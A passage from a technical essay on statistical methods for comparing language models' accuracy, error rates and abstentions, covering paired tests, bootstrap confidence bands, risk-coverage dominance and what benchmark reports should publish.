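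In the example, A leads by 3 points on each measure, and the 5th percentile of the resampled leads is about 0.7 points for correct answers and 0.9 for wrong ones. A is ahead on both measures in about 98 percent of the resamples. Requiring A to be ahead on both in 95 percent of resamples would be slightly stricter than needed under the principle.

Kalai and colleagues used a paired permutation test to compare the accuracy of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. If two models are equally good, it makes no difference which reply came from which model. The test therefore swaps the two models' results at random, question by question, and recalculates the difference in accuracy. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of permutations that give a difference at least as large as the real one. With 200,000 permutations, the p-value was below 0.01 both for o4-mini's lead of 4.6 points with no rule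 stated and for GPT-5-mini's lead of 1.6 points in the forced-answer run.

The reported test covers only accuracy, so it doesn't settle dominance by itself. But the models almost never abstained in the forced-answer run, so nearly every reply that wasn't correct was wrong. The published figures imply a z of at least 2.8 for GPT-5-mini's lower error rate. In that run, GPT-5-mini gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than o4-mini, and both differences are too large to be noise. It still didn't dominate on coverage and risk, because its coverage was 1 point lower. In the run with no stated rule, o4-mini gave more correct answers but also far more wrong ones, so neither model dominated.

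### Sources of noise

Resampling questions measures only one source of uncertainty. Others need separate treatment.

| Source | What might have been different | How to allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | another draw of questions from the same field | resample questions |
| Repeated samples | another reply from the same model to the same question | draw several replies and average their grades |
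| Grader | another grade for a doubtful reply | repeat the test under a second grading rule |
| Prompt | another wording of the instruction | repeat the test under each wording |
| Shared topics | another choice of topics | resample whole topics |

Kalai and colleagues averaged two replies per question. If half of the variance in a difference comes from sampling the replies, averaging two replies removes a quarter of the total variance, and averaging more can remove at most half. A comparison between a model and the same model with a filter can also use the same replies for both. Kalai and colleagues scored the plain model on the two replies that their consistency filter had used, so a lucky pair of replies helped both.

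A result can depend on a few doubtful grades. In the example, only A got 110 of the answers right, and regrading eight of these as abstentions would lower z from 2.18 to 1.63, just below the cut-off. Moon compared two ways of applying a stated threshold on 500 questions and reported that changing two or three grades per model version would erase the differences at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

Treating questions on the same topic as independent can overstate the evidence. Suppose the 1,000 questions came from 100 topics with ten questions each, and A's lead on one question had a correlation of 0.1 with its lead on another from the same topic. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, which would lower the two z values to 1.58 and 1.67. The accuracy test would no longer reject, so we could no longer conclude that A dominates. A bootstrap that resamples whole topics accounts for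 this correlation automatically.

A test under one prompt supports a claim about that prompt only. To claim dominance under each of four prompts, an evaluator can run both tests on each prompt and require all eight to reject at the 5 percent level, again without a correction for multiple testing.

### Tests for whole curves

Model A's risk-coverage curve dominates model B's only if A's risk is no higher at any coverage, so an evaluator has to compare the models at many points. These might be every 5 percentage points from 30 to 100 percent coverage. At each point, the evaluator subtracts A's risk from B's and divides the difference by its bootstrap standard error. The evaluator can conclude that A dominates B over that range only if the smallest of these z values is above 1.645. The answers have to be sorted again in each bootstrap resample, because the confidence threshold that gives 30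 percent coverage changes with the questions.

Economists use a similar test to find out whether one country has a smaller share of poor people than another at every plausible poverty line. Davidson and Duclos (2013) found in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* that a bootstrap version of this test can be much more reliable than the usual normal approximation. Their method assumes two independent samples. A follow-up paper, *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance: Some Further Results*, extends it to correlated samples, such as the results of two models answering the same questions.

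A confidence band shows more than whether one curve dominates another. Charts often show a separate 95 percent interval at each coverage, but the true curve has a more than 5 percent chance of falling outside at least one of them. In simulations of network data, *A Pairwise Differencing Distribution Regression Approach for Network Models* (2026) found that separate intervals contained the whole true curve less often as the number of points grew. Bands that accounted for all the points at once contained it close to the intended 95 percent of the time, or more often.

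*Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) gives a recipe for such a band. Let D(c) be A's measured lead at coverage c and s(c) its standard error. The bootstrap version of the recipe calculates, for each resample with lead D*(c),

T = the largest value of |D*(c) − D(c)| / s(c) over all coverages.

If C is the 95th percentile of T, the band runs from D(c) − C × s(c) to D(c) + C × s(c). With ten coverages, C is at most about 2.8, compared with 1.96 for a single interval. A band that lies entirely above zero shows that A dominates over the chosen range. This condition is stricter than the smallest-z test, but the band also lets a reader choose part of the range after seeing the results.

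Macskassy, Provost and Rosset (2005), in *ROC Confidence Bands*, recommended fixed-width bands for ROC curves because such bands don't assume that the scores are normally distributed. Any band may need a lot of data. *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) used samples of 5,000 to 20,000 to make its bands for a similar curve informative. These bands contained the true curve in all 1,200 simulations, so they were wider than a 95 percent band has to be.

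#### The low-coverage end

No test can show dominance down to zero coverage. Near zero, each model has released only a few answers, and the curves may differ by a single error, which gives a z of 1 however many questions the benchmark has. Davidson and Duclos derived the same limit for the lowest income in a sample and concluded that tests can establish dominance only over a restricted range.

Even if A makes no errors, an exact one-sided test can't reject the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level unless B gives at least five wrong answers. If B's risk is 4 percent, it makes five errors in 125 released answers on average. At 5 percent coverage, getting 125 released answers takes a benchmark of 2,500 questions.

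The evaluator should choose the range of coverages before looking at the curves. *Knowing When Not to Answer*, for example, reports risk at coverages of 80 and 90 percent because these are relevant in practice. If ten coverages gave independent tests, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one favored A by luck. Neighboring coverages share most of their answers, so the real chance is lower, but someone who searches for a favorable range will still find one too often.

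Davidson and Duclos describe one safe way to use the data to set a limit on the range. The evaluator fixes one end, such as 100 percent coverage, and extends the other for as long as the test rejects. The stopping point behaves like a confidence limit, and more data will usually extend the range. The evidence can still fall well short of the range that a user needs.

#### Lower AURC

A lower AURC, the average risk over all coverages, doesn't show dominance either, even if the difference is statistically significant. Much lower risk over part of the range can outweigh higher risk elsewhere, as it did for model U against model T in the earlier example. AURC is more useful for ruling dominance out, since a model with significantly higher AURC can't have the lower curve everywhere.

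### Starting from dominance or from no dominance

The tests described so far begin with the hypothesis that A does not dominate B and check whether the data rule it out. Davidson and Duclos note that most earlier tests in economics began with the opposite hypothesis, that one distribution dominates the other. It is easy to mistake a failure to reject that hypothesis for evidence of dominance.

Suppose the evaluator had used only 100 questions, with the same proportions as before. A alone gets 11 right and B alone gets 8. A alone gets 7 wrong and B alone gets 10. The z values are about 0.7 for both measures. With so little data, a test can't reject either the null hypothesis that A dominates B or the null hypothesis that B dominates A.

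| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A is significantly ahead on both measures | A dominates |
| A is significantly behind on at least one measure | A does not dominate |
| Anything else | unresolved |

Showing that model A does not dominate model B requires only one significant deficit, so the tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. With two measures, each one-sided test can use the 2.5 percent level, which requires a z of at least 1.96.

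Many comparisons end up unresolved. This often happens when one model is far ahead on error rate but only slightly ahead on accuracy. Finding "no significant difference" in accuracy doesn't mean the two models are equally accurate. In Moon, one method scored 0.004 above another at a threshold of 0.75, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.010. Moon calls this result uncertain and explicitly says it is not evidence of equivalence.

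It makes sense for a test to start by assuming dominance when someone has already claimed it. Arvanitis, McGee and Post (2026) give the example of an investment portfolio built to dominate a benchmark, which should continue to do so on new data. Similarly, an outside evaluator could try to refute a developer's claim that a new model is better than the old one at every coverage. If the evaluator finds no violation, how strongly that supports the claim depends on whether the test had enough questions to detect one.

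### When curves cross

Two measured curves can cross by chance when one model is better at every coverage, and they can fail to cross when the true curves do. To show that the true curves cross, the evaluator has to find that each model is significantly better than the other at some coverage. If the evaluator chose the two coverages beforehand, both tests can use the 5 percent level, because the claim requires both to be significant.

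Models V and W from the section on matched operating points meet this standard. V has lower risk at 30 percent coverage (z = 3.4) and W has lower risk at 50 percent (z = 3.5), assuming the two models' answers are independent. Neither model dominates, and their curves cross somewhere between those coverages.

The right conclusion is then that V is better at 30 percent coverage and W is better at 50 percent and above. Which model to use depends on the penalty for errors. Averaging each curve into a single number would hide this difference, which a user needs to know to choose between the models.

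If W's lead at 50 percent coverage were significant but V's lead at 30 percent were not, we could conclude that W is better at 50 percent, but the comparison at 30 percent would be unresolved. V's lead there could be noise, but that would not justify calling the models equal at 30 percent or saying that W dominates.

### Many models

When comparing many models, evaluators often draw the frontier, the set of models that no other model dominates. Luck has a large effect on which models are on it. If 36 models had identical true rates and luck affected correct and wrong answers independently, about four would be on the measured frontier and the rest would look dominated. A place on the frontier can also mean very little, since a program that declines every question has one unless another model makes no errors.

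The need for a correction depends on the claim.

- A dominates each of 11 other models: run both tests against every competitor, 22 in all, and require every one to reject at the 5 percent level.
- Some models in a group of 12 dominate others: correct for all 132 ordered pairs. If the models were identical, and their leads were correlated as in the example, uncorrected tests would produce nearly two false claims of dominance on average.

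Moon's study includes both situations. One hypothesis was that all 12 versions of small open models would score below zero at a stated threshold of 0.75. The test required the one-sided 95 percent upper limit to be below zero for every version, and it was. But this was one of six tests, any of which could have produced a finding on its own, so Moon applied Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 6, the next with 0.05 / 5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that fails.

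Moon also decided before grading that an effect below 0.10 would count as negligible. The 12 versions' average response to a stated threshold was 0.04, on a scale where exact compliance would be 1. That average was clearly above zero statistically, but its whole interval lay below 0.10. With enough questions, a dominance test can likewise confirm leads too small to affect any user.

#### Picking the winner

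Testing the top model after seeing the scores biases the comparison, because models come first partly through luck. If 12 models had the same true accuracy and the noise in the example applied to each pair, the top scorer would still be about 1.6 points above their average. An evaluator can avoid this bias by picking the leading model on half of the questions and testing it on the other half, though this reduces the test's power.

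*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) instead considers estimates that pull all the scores towards one another, which lowers the top score. It warns that these estimates may also understate a truly outstanding result. Another option is to select a set of models rather than a single best one. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes confidence sets that aim to contain all the nearly optimal models when several are close.

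#### Stochastic dominance across benchmarks

Researchers often test models on several benchmarks, and a model that wins on most of them may lose on one. If dominance requires a win on every benchmark, almost no model dominates another. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, propose comparing the distributions of results instead. Under their definition, generalized stochastic dominance (GSD), one classifier dominates another if its average utility is at least as high for every permitted utility function. A utility function combines several measures into one value, and it is permitted if better results never lower that value and if it respects the size of differences where these are meaningful.

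In their example, two classifiers each have results on four data sets.

| Data set | Accuracy and speed of C2 | Accuracy and speed of C3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

Neither C2 nor C3 wins on every data set. But when sorted, their results are identical except that C3 has a 0.99 where C2 has a 0.96. C3 therefore dominates if only the overall distribution matters, not which data set produced which result. That condition matters for language models because a hospital, for example, would not accept a loss on medical questions in exchange for a gain on sports questions.

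Jansen and colleagues applied the method to seven classifiers on 80 data sets, measuring accuracy, training time and prediction time. None of the seven was dominated when dominance required a win on every data set, while GSD left three undominated. They also tested whether one classifier, a support vector machine, belonged on the frontier, which means rejecting, for each of its six competitors, the hypothesis that the competitor dominates it. Claiming that it belongs on the frontier of all seven requires all six tests to reject at the 5 percent level. Finding the largest group in which the claim holds requires running each test at 5 percent divided by six.

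Four of the six tests were significant at that stricter level, so the support vector machine was significantly undominated within a group of five. Being undominated is a much weaker result than dominating the other four.

They then tested how much the result depended on treating the 80 data sets as a random sample, which benchmark collections seldom are. The result would have held even if up to seven of the data sets had come from a different, unknown source. The same check would suit a language-model benchmark divided into topics, since its designers chose the topics rather than sampling them at random.

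## Reporting a comparison that others can check

To repeat those tests, a reader needs the counts behind a comparison, the prompts that produced them, and each model's grade on every question. Laboratories and leaderboards publish only part of this.

### What laboratories and leaderboards publish

Anthropic describes each new Claude model in a system card, a document of test results and risk assessments. The *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes results on three factual benchmarks. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card, the models had no web search or other tools, each reply was graded as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the key result was the net score. For 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions, a chart in the card gives all three shares for five models. Mythos Preview was correct on 60.1 percent of the questions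 and uncertain on 12.9 percent, so it was incorrect on 27.0 percent.

Readers can calculate coverage and risk from those shares, but outsiders can't rerun 100Q-Hard because it is an internal benchmark. If it has 100 questions, as its name suggests, the accuracy figure also has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

OpenAI's 2025 article on hallucinations gave the shares of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers for two models on SimpleQA. Its system cards can be much less detailed than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, the AI commentator thezvi called that model's card "stingy" by comparison. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro described many tests without giving their results, and Anthropic's 150-page card had a few such gaps too. These judgments are about whole cards, not just the factual tests, and both companies have since released newer models.

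The AA-Omniscience leaderboard from Artificial Analysis includes enough data to calculate accuracy and error rate, but it doesn't separate partly correct answers from abstentions, so readers can calculate only ranges for coverage and risk.

| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 87.1% | 31.0% |
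| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 90–100% | 22–24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience | about 59% | about 5% | about 36% | 64–100% | 5–7% |

Coverage is highest and risk lowest if every reply in the "neither" column was partly correct and counts as answered. The reverse is true if they were all abstentions. Publishing the share of abstentions would remove this uncertainty. The leaderboard also lists its leading scores without confidence intervals.

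### A minimum report

The following is enough for a reader to recalculate the main results and test other conclusions.

| Part | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Models | exact versions, dates, safeguards and any fallback model |
| Prompts and settings | the full text of every prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, answers drawn, tools and length limit |
| Grading | the grader's prompt, the rules for doubtful replies, and agreement with human labels for each model |
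| Native point | counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with partly correct answers and policy refusals listed separately |
| Forced-answer run | the same counts, including replies that still declined |
| Curve or prompt grid | risk at several coverages and the confidence score used, or every point in the grid |
| Intervals | one for each difference between models |
| Results by question | each model's reply and grade, with a question number |

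The model's name alone may not identify what an evaluator tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. The two could therefore encode the same facts and still have different refusal counts.

Refusals can also make a published score ambiguous. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam and scored 53 percent. If the refusals counted as failures, the model got 58 percent of the questions it answered right. If the evaluators left the refusals out of the score, it got 48 percent of all the questions right. If a fallback model answered the refused questions, neither calculation applies.

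The rule for counting abstentions needs the same care. Moon scored the released version of OLMo 3 in two ways at a stated threshold of 0.75, and the results differed by 0.309 points per question. One method used a reply's content to decide whether it was an abstention, while the other counted it as one only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "not sure". This difference accounted for 0.273 points of the gap.

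Confidence intervals should preserve the pairing between models. Moon drew 2,000 resamples of the questions and used the same resamples for every model and prompt, keeping the mix of sources and popularity levels fixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a small drop in election-integrity scores as "within the margin of error". A summary can describe a result in words like these, but readers also need to know the size of the margin.

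Licences don't have to stop researchers from releasing results for each question. Moon published the code, prompts, question numbers and model outputs, and readers can rebuild the question texts from the original data sets. A benchmark that keeps its questions secret to stop models from training on them can still publish grades by question number, which is all that McNemar's test or a paired bootstrap requires. It can also publish a sample of its questions. When Artificial Analysis compared net scores on public and private questions for 86 models, the public questions were a good guide to the private ones, with a correlation of 0.991 and public scores 0.2 points lower on average.

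Readers also need to know which analyses the evaluator planned. Moon fixed the main hypotheses before the main run and stored a hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Moon acknowledges that this record is mostly self-attested. An outside timestamp shows that the plan existed before grading, but some outputs already existed by then. Moon also repeated the hypothesis tests without 86 questions that overlapped with the models' published training data, and no outcome changed.

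A dated list of corrections is also useful. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has one, which records that the company removed a quotation a day after publication because the quotation came from a different model.

### Stating the conclusion over a range of penalties

A conclusion such as "GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini for error penalties above 0.08" is more useful than a ranking, because readers can apply their own penalty. The easiest way to find such a range is to plot each model's score against the penalty.

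Penalties have no upper limit, so it is convenient to put the threshold t on the horizontal axis instead and divide the score by 1 + L, as before. With accuracy c and error rate w, the rescaled score is

c × (1 − t) − w × t = c − (c + w) × t.

This is a straight line. It starts at the model's accuracy when t = 0, falls at a rate equal to its coverage, and ends at minus its error rate when t = 1.

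For Claude Mythos Preview on 100Q-Hard, the line is 60.1 − 87.1t. It reaches zero at t = 0.69, which corresponds to a penalty of 2.2. At any higher penalty, a program that always abstained would score higher than these replies.

A partial result can still support a conclusion over a range. If a reader knows that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, got 41 percent right on the same test but has not seen the rest of the chart in the card, the model's error rate could be anything from 0 to 59 percent.

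| Error penalty | Threshold | Mythos Preview, rescaled score | Opus 4.6, possible rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.1 | 41.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 31.1 | 7.7 to 27.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 16.6 | −9.0 to 20.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −5.2 | −34.0 to 10.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −18.3 | −49.0 to 4.1 |

Mythos Preview has 19.1 more correct answers per 100 questions and at most 27.0 more wrong ones, so it scores higher at any penalty below 19.1 / 27.0, or 0.71. Above that, which model scores higher depends on Opus 4.6's error rate. If that rate was 20 percent, for example, Mythos Preview would lead only at penalties below 2.7. If it was 27 percent or more, Mythos Preview would lead at every penalty.

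A description in words can be enough to bound the range of penalties over which one model is better. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net score. The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each incorrect answer, so the two models must have equal scores at some penalty below 1. Mythos 5.1 is therefore better only for someone who loses less from a wrong answer than they gain from a correct one.

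The crossing point for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon is about 0.54, but because the leaderboard rounds its scores, it could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.60. Before allowing for sampling error, a careful conclusion would be that Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher for penalties below 0.48 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher for penalties above 0.60.

The difference between two straight lines is also a straight line, so if model A is truly ahead at both ends of a range, it is ahead everywhere in between. To check that A's lead over a range is not just noise, an evaluator can test the lead at each end at the 5 percent level and claim the whole range if both results are significant. For "all penalties above 3", the evaluator tests the score at a penalty of 3 and the error rate. Testing both ends of the full chart, t = 0 and t = 1, is the same as testing whether A has more correct answers and fewer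 wrong ones.

This shortcut works only if the models' replies stay the same at every penalty. If a filter adjusts the threshold to suit each penalty, the plot should show each model's best score at that penalty, and the crossing point can move. For example, if model V from the section on matched operating points always answers 30 percent of the questions and model W 70 percent, V overtakes W at a penalty of about 2.0. If each uses its best threshold at every penalty, V overtakes W only at about 2.7. So at a penalty of 2.3, which model is better depends on whether the user can change the threshold. If the prompt states the penalty, the models have to be run separately for each penalty.

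### Stating the scoring rule in ordinary benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues want developers of ordinary benchmarks to state the scoring rule in the prompt, instead of leaving a few specialized hallucination tests to measure abstention. The strongest reason is that developers compete on the ordinary benchmarks, where admitting ignorance usually earns no points. OpenAI argues that no model will reach 100 percent accuracy, because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain.

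A stated rule would also make comparisons fairer, since models would no longer each have to decide what "confident" means.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds on benchmarks and still guess in ordinary conversations. Moon's training experiments give some reason to worry about this. Copies of OLMo 3 trained on two stated thresholds did not consistently follow thresholds they had not been trained on. A copy trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test that Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions often did not match the rule it was trained on. Moon used small models and one training recipe, so larger models may generalize better.

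The reform is still worth adopting, because a benchmark with no stated rule also applies a penalty, but without stating it in the prompt. But each benchmark should use several thresholds, including some that developers don't know beforehand, and include a run with no stated rule to show what ordinary users would get.

The score under a stated rule is also hard to interpret alone. At a threshold of 0.75, the three versions of OLMo 3 that Moon tested abstained on 48 to 70 percent of the questions and the three versions of Tulu 3 on 5 to 6 percent, yet all six scored below zero. When told to always answer, the 12 versions in the study answered 35 to 61 percent of the questions correctly. A negative score could therefore come from a lack of knowledge, from poor decisions about when to answer, or from both.

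Moon recommends reporting three things to help tell these apart: how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the stated threshold, and which questions it answers. The first two require only results at two or more thresholds. The third requires a forced-answer run and a confidence score for a comparison at matched coverage. A report should also include forced-answer accuracy, because a model can be good at selecting which questions to answer and still get very few right when it has to answer them all.

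### Cost and the wish for one number

The extra runs are cheaper than they may seem. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. If a question takes 100 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the nine-run prompt grid on 1,000 questions costs about $190. If the model reasons at length and uses 5,000 output tokens per question, the grid costs about $1,800. A smaller report with a native run, a forced-answer run and a run under the planned system prompt would cost between $60 and $600. Grading costs extra, and hand labels probably take more effort than everything else. Still, Moon produced most of the minimum report as an independent researcher using open models.

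A leaderboard can also reasonably sort its rows by a single number if it shows the penalty used. Averaging over many penalties still involves choosing how heavily to penalize errors. For a model whose replies don't change, the average rescaled score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is half the net score, so it gives the same ranking as a penalty of 1. Averaging rescaled scores over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 gives the same ranking as a penalty of 2.3. Those thresholds correspond to penalties from 1 to 9, and averaging the original scores over that range of penalties gives the same ranking as a penalty of 5. Moon reports results on both scales when the choice of scale affects their interpretation.

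A leaderboard could let readers set the penalty for wrong answers and re-sort the models, since this requires only each model's accuracy and error rate. Showing coverage next to the score would also reveal when a model ranks well by declining almost every question.

One operating point is enough for a fixed deployment with a known prompt and known costs. Suppose a company will run one of two models behind the same system prompt, can't add a filter, and estimates that a wrong answer costs it three to five times as much as a correct one earns. It can test both models with that prompt on its own questions and compare their scores at penalties of 3 and 5. If the same model is significantly ahead at both, the company can choose it without tracing a curve. If the order changes between 3 and 5, a better estimate of the cost of an error will help more than another benchmark run.
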